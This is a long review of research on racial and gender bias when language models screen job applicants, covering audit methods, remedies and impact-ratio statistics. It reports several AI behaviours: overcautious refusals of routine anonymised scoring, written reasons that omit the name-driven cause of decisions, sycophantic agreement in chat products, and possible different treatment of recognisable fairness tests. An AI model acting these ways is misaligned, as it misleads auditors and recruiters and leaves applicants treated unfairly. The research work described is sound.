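Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison. Each list contained four different applications, from strong to weak, with one name from each racial group. From list to list, the researchers rotated the names across the applications, roughly like this:

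| | Strongest file | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| List 2 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| List 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| List 4 | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

Each list looks like an ordinary set of applicants, and the person ranked last may simply have the weakest file. But over the full set of lists, each group has files of every quality equally often, so a lasting difference in average rank must come from the names. The researchers also rotated the order on the page so that each group appeared in each position equally often. They made placebo lists, in which all four names came from the same racial and gender group, to see how large a difference the method produces when race and gender can't be the cause.

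The first 150 hiring lists were too few for a precise estimate, so the researchers added 600 more after seeing the first result, which they disclose. Across all 750 lists, Black applicants ranked within 0.008 places of white ones on average. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin stated in advance, put any gap below 0.052 places. The margin was 0.067 places, the largest ranking gap in Lukk's study, so the experiment can rule out a penalty that large.

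The lending and triage experiments cannot rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's. They had no extra lists, and the smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 places in lending (about twice the margin) and 0.232 in triage (about three and a half times the margin). The ratings were more precise, and they rule out effects of the published size in all three fields.

Even the hiring result has two limits. The reported bound applies to Black applicants, although the margin comes from Lukk's result for Asian claimants. The models could also declare ties, whereas a recruiter who asks for the best five does not allow them. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that part of the reversal in earlier work may come from forcing a strict order. They also reran Lukk's charity appeals on their own five models. Both effects were in the published direction, but the margins of error were too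 wide to confirm either.

### Forced choices

Results on gender give a reason to take forced choices seriously. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, showed 22 models pairs of CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. He then swapped the names and asked again. Over about 30,700 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model picked women more often than men. When the models instead scored the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's advantage was negligible, and no single model showed a significant difference.

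Part of the explanation may be that two similar CVs can both score 8, which hides any slight preference that a forced choice would reveal. If so, names matter most when candidates are nearly equal, which is also when a recruiter is most likely to ask for help. Rozado tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gender gap in current ones. But their study allowed ties, so it doesn't show whether current models would still favour women when forced to choose.

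### Formats that barely register qualifications

A format can also hide bias because its answers barely respond to any differences between candidates. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) measured how well different formats pick up real differences. For each of 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, ranging from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, they generated a résumé that met only the essential requirements. They made weaker versions by deleting one to three of those requirements, and stronger versions by adding one to three desirable extras. This gave 210 résumés whose order of merit was known in advance. Human experts agreed with the intended order in about 80% of the comparisons they checked.

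Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six formats: pass or fail, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. The 0–100 score generally worked best. After the researchers deleted three essential requirements, the average score fell for all 14 jobs with three of the models and for 13 with the fourth. With pass or fail, the shortlisting rate fell for 12 jobs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but for only two with Nemotron-3-Ultra.

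For a backend software engineer job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0, the version without three essential requirements 59.5, and the version with three extras 81.2. When asked for a yes-or-no decision instead, it shortlisted all three every time. A yes-or-no correspondence audit of that job would probably find no bias, because an applicant with any name would pass. Gao's experiment has a similar limitation. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered yes for 91% of candidates, so a name could change the outcome only for the few near the model's cut-off.

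The same score means different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best matched each model's own pass-or-fail decisions, and found cut-offs ranging from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A recruiter who interviews every candidate scoring above 65 is therefore applying a stricter standard with some models than with others. Checklists are also unreliable. When an essential qualification was missing, MiniMax-M3 detected this only 26% of the time, and the best model 87%.

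The team also added names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people to the résumés. Three models showed no significant differences in scores, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Its own cut-off was about 56, so a pass-or-fail screen would probably have passed both groups and looked fair. A recruiter who interviewed only the highest scorers could still have chosen one group over the other.

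### The order of the candidates

A position effect is a change in a candidate's result caused only by their place in the list. In Rozado's experiment, it was larger than the gender effect. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time, 13.5 points above an even split, compared with 6.9 points above for female candidates. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first CV and one favoured the second. Labels that suggest an order also had some influence. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time.

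A candidate's position in the list still affects how current models rank them. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised lists, the candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, or one place in about nine lists. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender in any of the three fields. Position matters at least about as much as race or gender, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure that it matters more.

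Roy and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction. All four models they tested chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, which the researchers submitted in all 24 possible orders, the best candidate was most likely to be chosen when listed last.

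It isn't clear why the direction differs. Rozado's pairs were closely matched, whereas one of Roy's candidates was clearly better, and the models and prompts also differed. A recruiter cannot correct for order by assuming the first candidate always has the advantage.

A well-designed audit rotates the order of the candidates, so position effects cancel out across thousands of requests. These effects don't arise in audits that submit one candidate at a time, such as Gaebler's and Gao's. But a recruiter who uploads a folder once gets the full effect. If the folder is sorted by surname, Anderson comes before Zhang for every vacancy, and a model that rates early files higher will keep favoring the same people. Because surnames differ between ethnic groups, a position effect could then cause a disparate impact, even if the model ignores names.

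### The wording of the request

Vohra and Ravikiran rewrote their rating and ranking instructions in two ways and repeated part of the hiring experiment. The wording at first seemed to matter a lot. With one version, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names averaged 3.43. This gap was much wider than the one in the main hiring ratings, and it ran in the opposite direction.

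The cause was a mistake in how this part of the experiment matched names to applications. Black names had been assigned to weaker applications, which already averaged 2.96 under the original instruction, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications under each wording, the effect shrank to 0.01 or 0.02 points, and a rerun with evenly distributed names confirmed that almost no effect remained. An auditor could easily make the same mistake with real applicants, because nobody balances the strength of their applications across racial groups.

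Rewording the question did not change the measured bias, but the rewordings were mild. For example, "rate its priority" became "score its priority", and every version asked for a bare number. The experiment did not cover recruiters who want different things, such as one who asks which candidate has the most payroll experience and another who asks who would suit a young team. *Minimal But Conditional* found almost no bias under its looser prompts, which is some reassurance.

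### The wording of the job advert

Recruiters usually paste in the job advert as well, so its language becomes part of the prompt. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested whether the advert's language changes how models treat different groups. Both work for Recruit, a Japanese recruitment company. They had six small open-weight models act as recruitment agents and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate.

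Half of the adverts in the gender experiment used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and the other half used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive". Women averaged 6.72 for the first kind and 7.53 for the second. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The job titles also differed between the two kinds of advert, but the effect on women remained when the researchers showed the models only the descriptions.

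For race, the researchers wrote two versions of 20 adverts. One welcomed candidates from under-represented backgrounds, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". The average scores were:

| Candidate's stated race | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
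| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

With the "cultural fit" advert, every non-white group still scored at least as high as white candidates, but the large advantage these groups had with the inclusive advert mostly disappeared. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty on non-white candidates, whose scores did fall further than those of white candidates. The gender result is similar, with women scoring 0.42 points above men with the cooperative adverts and 0.13 below with the competitive ones. However, one model, Mistral, scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the advert stressed cultural fit.

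The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen with real applications. The prompt stated the candidate's race or gender and added "No other background is provided", so the model had almost no other information to use. A real résumé has pages of relevant detail and usually only hints at race. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading chat assistants probably have. They were also asked to recommend a job to a person, not to screen applicants for a job. Still, the study identifies a source of variation that most name-swapping audits hold fixed, because they compare candidates for the same advert.

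### When the test looks like a test

Four applications that are identical except for names associated with different racial groups do not resemble ordinary recruiting work. If a model treats an obvious fairness test differently from normal work, the test result will be misleading.

Lukk found a pattern that could be explained this way. He asked the models to divide $10,000 among several people appealing for help. When the appeals were identical except for names that signalled race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When he disguised the comparison by giving each person a different story, it did so only 2% of the time. The average gap rose from $36 to $121 for race and from $25 to $102 for gender.

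Part of that rise could be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of the gaps, so random variation alone produces a figure above zero, and the amounts vary more when the stories differ. He also offers an innocent explanation for the equal splits, that people with identical needs should get identical amounts, but he doubts it fully accounts for them because the gaps returned once he disguised the comparison.

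Vohra and Ravikiran directly measured how often models recognize a bias test. In a new session, they showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. With the obvious racial comparisons, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of options 100% of the time. When the models answered in their own words, 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test.

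But the models also gave tied ranks in every list where otherwise identical candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those lists fairness tests just as often. The ties may therefore mean only that the applications were equally good. Identical content and an obvious test always occurred together in this experiment, so it cannot show which one caused the ties.

The disguise seems to have worked, although the models' answers depended on how they were asked. When asked to choose from set options, the models called 70% of the disguised lists fairness tests, but they said the same of 74% of the placebo lists, which contained no racial comparison, so the option itself evidently prompted the answer. In their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised lists and none of the single applications as fairness tests. That is encouraging for audits that submit one candidate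 at a time, like most of those in the previous section. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because what a model writes about a request afterwards may not reflect how it processed the request the first time.

### From the laboratory to the chat window

All of these experiments differ from informal use in ways that could affect the measured bias. Vohra and Ravikiran reached the models through programming interfaces, set the temperature to zero, switched off reasoning where they could, and told the models to return only numbers. Roy and colleagues and Kitahara and Yamaguchi also used a temperature of zero. Rozado came closer to ordinary use, with varied prompts, random temperatures and answers written out in full, but he cleared the conversation before each request. The hiring rankings put at most four candidates in a prompt, whereas a recruiter may upload twenty résumés and then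 challenge the first shortlist.

These differences do not necessarily make bias worse. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched reasoning on for two models, the advantage for Black applicants in the hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The test was small and exploratory, but many chat products now reason before they answer, so the laboratory figure may be too high for them.

Auditors could avoid some of this guesswork by testing the consumer products themselves. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way, though not on hiring. They sent the same questions to each product and to the closest matching model available through a programming interface, within seconds of each other. Across nine standard tests, the products' accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower on average. The products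 were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the products and 96.9% of the time through the programming interfaces.

Two of the nine tests are relevant to recruitment. One checks whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when it answers questions about people. Through the programming interface, GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than GPT-5.3 Instant, scoring 92.8% to 91.5%. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.3 Instant did better, scoring 93.9% to 90.8%. An employer who chose the model that appeared less biased through the programming interface would have picked the worse one for staff using ChatGPT. The other test measures sycophancy by checking whether a model takes the writer's side in a dispute even after the researchers reverse the roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse in the chat product than through the programming interface.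 A recruiter who hints at a favourite could therefore get more agreement from the chat product than programming interface results would suggest.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the programming interface behave like the product. Adding system prompts that had circulated publicly made its answers about as inconsistent as the product's but barely changed the gap in accuracy. Adjusting the temperature and the amount of reasoning did not close the gap either. Some of it may come from comparing slightly different models, because the companies don't reveal exactly which version answers in the chat window. Either way, no available combination of settings lets an auditor reliably reproduce what the recruiter uses.

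The gap also changes from one model to the next. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, found that ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour was nearly twice as intense through the programming interface as in the chat window. With ChatGPT-5 the differences between the two were much smaller, and the chat window did worse. An auditor therefore cannot measure the gap once and apply the same correction to later models.

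Neither *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) nor the audit by Wang and colleagues tested a hiring task. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tracked eight behaviours, such as referring a user to professional help. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and opened a new chat for every question. The two audits show that the product can differ from the laboratory model, but not whether it treats applicants of different races or sexes more equally or less equally than the laboratory model does.

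Memory may be the hardest part to test, because it differs for every user and changes over time. Developers are already working on hiring assistants that learn from it. *Procedure Inference as Memory* (2026) tests how well such assistants work out, over two weeks of simulated recruiting, which of a recruiter's requirements are strict and which are flexible. It measures accuracy, efficiency and the amount of stored text the assistant has to retrieve, but not bias. Such an assistant might notice that a recruiter has rejected several people with employment gaps, and mark down the next such applicant for a different job, even though the recruiter never typed that rule.

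## Can instructions or the removal of names make the model's judgement fair?

A recruiter might tell the assistant to ignore race and sex, or delete the names before pasting in the résumés. An instruction leaves the name in the prompt, so it works only if the model's training makes it ignore the name when told to. Deleting the name works only if nothing else in the résumé reveals the candidate's race or sex.

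### Instructions that stopped working when the prompt named an employer

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested instructions on up to 120 real résumés of IT workers. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and asked the models for a yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes one of the models they tested.)

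Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. A more emphatic one stressed the legal consequences and prohibited both favouring and harming disadvantaged groups. Another told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest was a three-paragraph statement about neutrality.

In the bare version, the prompt gave no details about the employer. In the realistic version, it named Meta as the employer, listed the locations and included text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The table shows the gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions and calculated from the paper's detailed results. Negative numbers mean the model favoured Black candidates.

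| Model | Bare prompt (white minus Black, points) | Meta's details added | Meta's details, after editing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.1 | −8.9 | not possible |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.5 | −8.4 | not possible |
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −6.6 | not possible |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |

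The models also favoured women over men in the realistic version, usually by a smaller margin. Meta's text praises diversity, which could have explained the direction of the gap, so Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages and repeated the test with Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. The gaps stayed about the same size.

No single wording worked best for every model, so a recruiter can't assume that an instruction that works in one assistant will work in another. With Meta's details in the prompt, the short legal reminder left a racial gap of 1.3 points in GPT-4o but 11.3 points in Claude Sonnet 4. The emphatic instruction was by far the most effective for Mistral, but with Gemini it left a gap twice as large as the instruction about hidden assumptions did.

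Part of the change probably comes from stricter judgements. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the bare version, which left little room for a name to matter, but 40% in the realistic one. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 82% of candidates under both one of the bare prompts and one of the Meta prompts, yet the racial gap was 1.4 points with the bare prompt and 7.5 with the Meta prompt.

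The experiment's detailed results cover only prompts with an anti-bias instruction, so they show that bias can persist despite an instruction but not how much the instruction helped. The prompts also lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real recruiter would usually paste in.

### Asking for reasons

Karvonen and Marks also had models write a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer. When the prompt included details about Meta, this brought Gemini's racial gap close to zero, though GPT-4o still had a gap of nearly 4 points. When they then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, the gaps rose to about 8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (which replaced Claude Sonnet 4 in this test), 7 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4o.

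Under this rule and one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of white candidates, an impact ratio of 0.5.

Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasons for mentions of race or gender and found none, even in the 63 cases where Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on the same résumé when the name changed. In one case, it accepted a candidate called Tamika Williams and described her military IT experience as transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly military. A recruiter who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

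### Two more tests of instructions

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, the study set in Japan, tested a single instruction more thoroughly. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, paired each with twelve men's and twelve women's names, and had five models score the candidates from 1 to 10 for a job at a fictional company. Résumés with women's names scored 0.162 points higher on average, equivalent to a full extra point for about one in six of them.

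*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, and not to infer gender from the name. The instruction reduced the gender gap by 0.023 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be as large as 0.068 points, or about 40% of the gap, so the instruction may help modestly but does not eliminate the gap. With the instruction added, all five models significantly favoured women, including Llama 3.3, which had shown no significant preference before.

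*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, posted in April 2026, tested prompts with an added line about upholding the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. The study grew out of a 2024 thesis and used models from that time, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so its results are mainly of historical interest. The line did not reliably reduce gender bias, and in one test it seems to have created some. When pronouns signalled gender, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions showed no significant gender difference under the plain prompt (*p* = 0.26), but with the added line they showed a difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have treated the mention of diversity as a request to favour some candidates.

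Asking for reasons didn't reliably help in that study either, and it made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. However, the study's measure of bias is calculated from *p*-values, which depend on how confidently a test can detect a difference as well as on its size. A remedy that halved a large gap could therefore show up as no improvement.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks proposed a remedy that works inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector. Some of the information in these vectors lies along particular directions. If the vectors for résumés with men's names consistently differ in one direction from those for résumés with women's names, a researcher can find that direction and remove the difference.

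The method, called affine concept editing, has four steps at each layer:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios that differ in the person's race or gender. Average the activation vectors for each group, which gives **r**<sub>+</sub> for one group and **r**<sub>−</sub> for the other.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, so that a few very variable ones do not dominate, and scale the result to length one. This gives the direction **u**.
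3. Find the neutral point *b* halfway between the two groups along that direction: *b* = ½(⟨**r**<sub>+</sub>, **u**⟩ + ⟨**r**<sub>−</sub>, **u**⟩).
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace every activation vector **v** with **v**′ = **v** − (⟨**v**, **u**⟩ − *b*)**u**.

Suppose white names average 3 along the race direction and Black names average 1. The neutral point is the midpoint, 2, and the edit moves every vector to 2 along that direction while leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The researchers apply the edit for race and gender together. They chose the midpoint because the simpler method of setting the value to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

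The last column of the table shows the result for the four open-weight models. On average the racial gap almost disappeared, even though the directions came from invented scenarios and the test used real résumés. Some individual prompts still produced gaps, the largest being a 5.4-point preference for women in Gemma 3 12B.

The edit also had side effects. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. With Meta's details in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. Before the edit, it had accepted about 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates, so it became more lenient towards both groups, which was not necessary to close the gap.

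*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which used some of the same résumés, found a direction that tracks how expert a person appears to be. Here too, pushing activations along the direction changed the models' hiring decisions. The paper also found that tests of a model's answers often understate the distinctions it makes internally between groups.

This remedy requires reading and overwriting the model's activations while it runs, which nobody can do from a chat window or through the programming interfaces for closed models such as GPT-4o. The developer could make the edit for everyone. An employer with its own engineers could also make it in an open-weight model on its own computers, but that would amount to building a dedicated tool.

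### Deleting the names

In the Japanese study, deleting the name worked far better than the instruction. In the data for this comparison, women had an advantage of 0.139 points, which fell by 0.135 when an automatic filter replaced every name with a placeholder. The advantage had to shrink, because the two versions of each résumé differed only in the name and were identical without it. The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but it cannot show that deleting names would work on real applications, where men's and women's résumés also differ in other ways.

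GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the requests that contained the filter's placeholder, so the researchers had to leave it out of this comparison. The other models gave identical prompts the same score only 83% of the time, even at temperature zero.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether bias remains when résumés have no names. They wrote a nameless résumé for each of 100 real job adverts in Singapore, then added a short section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested a man or woman from one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club and building custom PCs, while one for a Malay woman listed Malay, traditional dance and performing at weddings. They gave the resulting 4,000 résumés to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini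 3 Pro.

The models that the researchers asked to guess each candidate's group were nearly always right. The researchers then tested Gemini 3 Flash as they removed the details step by step, and scored its guesses on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without the languages, its score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Its score for gender was 0.47 when the résumé listed only languages, 0.77 with school activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

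The details also affected which groups did well. When each résumé competed against the same résumé without the extra section, the win rates of the best- and worst-placed groups differed by 6.5 percentage points in the average model. Résumés that suggested the candidate was a Chinese man did best overall, and those that suggested an Indian or Malay candidate did worst. When the models scored résumés one at a time, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of what most studies with names have found. If an employer deleted names because a model preferred women, the model could therefore still be biased, but towards men.

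Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so their figures show how models can react but don't measure how often real applicants lose out. Belonging to a robotics club might also be a legitimate advantage for an engineer. But the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations. In a smaller test of four models where only the stated language differed, the version listing Chinese still won most often, although none of the jobs required a language.

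Asking the models for reasons reduced the gap between groups no more reliably here than in the earlier experiments. In the head-to-head comparisons, the gap shrank in nine models and grew in the other nine. When the models gave scores, it shrank in eight and grew in ten.

A university can also indicate a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership of a university's alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a white one. With details about Meta and an anti-bias instruction in the prompt, Mistral and Gemma 3 12B each favoured the graduates of the historically Black institutions by about 7.6 points. The universities may also differ in prestige, but editing the race direction removed most of the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of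 the reason.

Even ordinary wording can reveal an applicant's gender if they used a chat assistant to write their résumé. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés from 30 real career profiles, each under 40 different names. They then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Given one résumé written under a man's name and one under a woman's, a simple statistical classifier could still tell which was which about 90% of the time for ChatGPT and 92% for Gemini. The models tended to use *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, under women's names, and used *Fachmann* or *Profi* more under men's. The classifier could barely distinguish résumés written under Turkish names from those written under German ones. Leininger and colleagues point out that a detectable signal is not evidence of discrimination, and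 they did not test whether it would affect a screening model's judgements.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than they appear to. Instructions seemed to work in Karvonen and Marks's bare prompts, where most candidates passed and there was little bias to remove. They failed in that study's realistic prompts and in the Japanese study's prompt, which named an employer, described a role and asked for scores fine enough to show small preferences. Removing names worked in the Japanese study because the name was the only difference between candidates, and fell short in the Singapore study because the researchers had deliberately added other clues. Most real résumés probably fall between these two cases.

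### Has anyone repeated the 2025 result on current models?

The models in the 2025 experiment are now old, and only parts of the result have been confirmed on newer ones. The closest follow-up, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), reused the résumés with job descriptions attached. It used a language model to suggest features that might sway a decision, created versions of each résumé with and without each feature, and checked whether the tested model's reasoning cited it. Across seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4, the study found preferences of about 3 to 5 points for women and for names associated with Black people. The models rarely cited gender or race in their reasoning. These findings support the direction of the 2025 result, but the study did not compare prompts with and without company details, and several of its models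 date from the same period.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), models generally selected white men least often, but GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups. Gao and colleagues found gaps of 1.6 points or less in the four models released in 2026, even though every prompt named the employer and location. Their prompts included no culture statement, top-10% rule or anti-bias instruction. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no significant bias in five recent models, but they used minimal prompts, and the 2025 models had looked fair under that condition too. The Japanese study did test an instruction on one 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still favoured women.

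None of these studies repeated the decisive comparison on 2026 models, giving them the same résumés and instructions with and without an employer's details. The large gaps of 2025 may have shrunk, as name bias in general seems to have, but finding no bias with a prompt that omits those details isn't enough to show that.

### What an ordinary user can do

Deleting names has better support than instructing the model to be fair. The names have to be deleted before the résumé enters the chat, because they remain in the conversation even if the recruiter later asks the assistant to ignore or remove them. Email addresses, pronouns, photographs and file names can reveal the same information. A plain label such as "Candidate 12" may cause fewer refusals than a privacy placeholder, though none of these studies tested this.

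A recruiter can also remove hobbies, clubs and languages if the job does not require them. Universities and past employers are harder to remove because they are part of the candidate's qualifications. Editing twenty résumés by hand would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save. The filter in the Japanese study caught every name, so an employer could automate the removal of names, perhaps together with a fixed prompt. A recruiter with a personal account is unlikely to set this up.

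An anti-bias instruction is easy to add, but its presence is not evidence that the shortlist is fair. Asking for judgements based on listed job requirements is probably safer than mentioning diversity, given what happened with GPT-3.5, although these experiments did not compare the two directly.

Neither instructions nor removing names addresses a neutral-looking rule, such as rejecting everyone with an employment gap. The general models in the Eightfold study produced low impact ratios even without names. Removing names also makes such disparities harder to notice, because calculating selection rates by group requires knowing each applicant's group.

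## How can disparate impact be measured when each user writes a different prompt?

Most of the experiments above changed only the names. Such a test estimates the effect of a name for one model version, one prompt and one set of résumés. Disparate impact depends on everything in the actual applicants' files, so a model can produce it even if names don't affect its output.

Gaebler and colleagues call the name swap a conservative measure of disparate impact because it can miss penalties for traits that correlate with race or sex. A model that deleted names and pronouns before judging anyone would pass every name-swap test but could still impose such penalties. This limitation appears to matter in practice. When they removed names and pronouns from the Texas teachers' files, the impact ratios barely changed, and the models could still infer race and gender accurately from what remained.

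An audit needs both measures because they can also diverge the other way. Suppose a model gives lower scores to applicants with typically Black names, but the Black applicants for one job happen to be better qualified. Their selection rate may then equal everyone else's, and only the name swap would detect the bias.

### The four-fifths rule as a statistic

As formulas for a group *g*, the two measures from the first section are

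selection rate *s<sub>g</sub>* = (people selected from *g*) / (applicants from *g*)

impact ratio = *s<sub>g</sub>* / (highest selection rate of any group).

Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), American enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can also count if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". (The agency that enforces employment discrimination law has proposed withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the arithmetic is useful whatever its legal force.)

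An audit should report the selection rates along with their ratio, because the same two-percentage-point gap can pass or fail depending on how selective the employer is. Rates of 50% and 48% give 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, while rates of 8% and 6% give 0.06/0.08 = 0.75.

With few applicants, the ratio also produces many false alarms. If a fair method gives everyone a 20% chance of selection and is applied to 50 people from each of two groups, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by luck about 56% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, this happens about 1% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, a simulation study, found the same problem and reported that adding a significance test removed many of the false alarms.

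A significance test alone isn't enough either. With 100,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, although their ratio is 0.99. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, also warn that developers now use these tests as targets while building a model, whereas courts apply them retrospectively to decide whether a challenged practice deserves further scrutiny. A model tuned to pass a test on one set of applicants may fail it with other applicants, or with a prompt the developer never tried.

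Estimating the ratio of two groups' selection rates reliably takes many applicants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 25% and 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,100 applicants from each group. For rates of 5% and 4%, which have the same ratio of 0.8, the auditor needs about 6,700 from each group. Gaebler and colleagues had 801 applicants in all, of whom about 80 were Hispanic. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary of the study from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which funded it, describes the ratios as too imprecise for strong conclusions.

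### Choosing what to estimate

A dedicated tool has one selection method and therefore one impact ratio per group, but each prompt to a chat assistant is in effect a separate method. Calculating an impact ratio for ChatGPT therefore requires first deciding how to combine results from different prompts.

One option is the average over prompts as people actually use them. If *w<sub>gq</sub>* is the share of group *g*'s applicants whom recruiters judge with prompt *q*, and *s<sub>gq</sub>* is the group's selection rate under that prompt, then the group's overall selection rate is

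*s<sub>g</sub>* = Σ<sub>*q*</sub> *w<sub>gq</sub>* *s<sub>gq</sub>*.

Suppose an employer's recruiters use two prompts, a lenient one that treats two groups of applicants alike and a strict one that does not. The share of applicants screened with each prompt is the same in both groups.

| Prompt | Share of applicants | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
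| Strict | 30% | 10% | 7% | 0.70 |
| Both together | 100% | 38% | 37.1% | 0.98 |

The overall ratio of 0.98 is close to parity because nearly all the successful applicants were screened with the lenient prompt. Group B applicants screened with the strict prompt still faced a ratio of 0.70.

The average can mislead in the opposite direction when the groups are screened with different prompts. Suppose one prompt selects 50% of applicants from each group and a stricter one selects 10% from each. The strict prompt is used for 30% of group A and 50% of group B, perhaps because they apply for different jobs. Group A's overall selection rate is still 38%, but group B's is 30%, a ratio of 0.79. The employer would fail the four-fifths rule, although neither prompt treats the groups differently. An auditor who saw only the totals might blame the model for a gap caused by which jobs each group applied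 for.

For these reasons, the result for each user or job matters too. Twenty applicants for a single vacancy are too few to measure it, as the first section showed. But an auditor can run the recruiter's prompt on hundreds of other suitable résumés, which gives a usable estimate for that prompt even if the recruiter used it only once.

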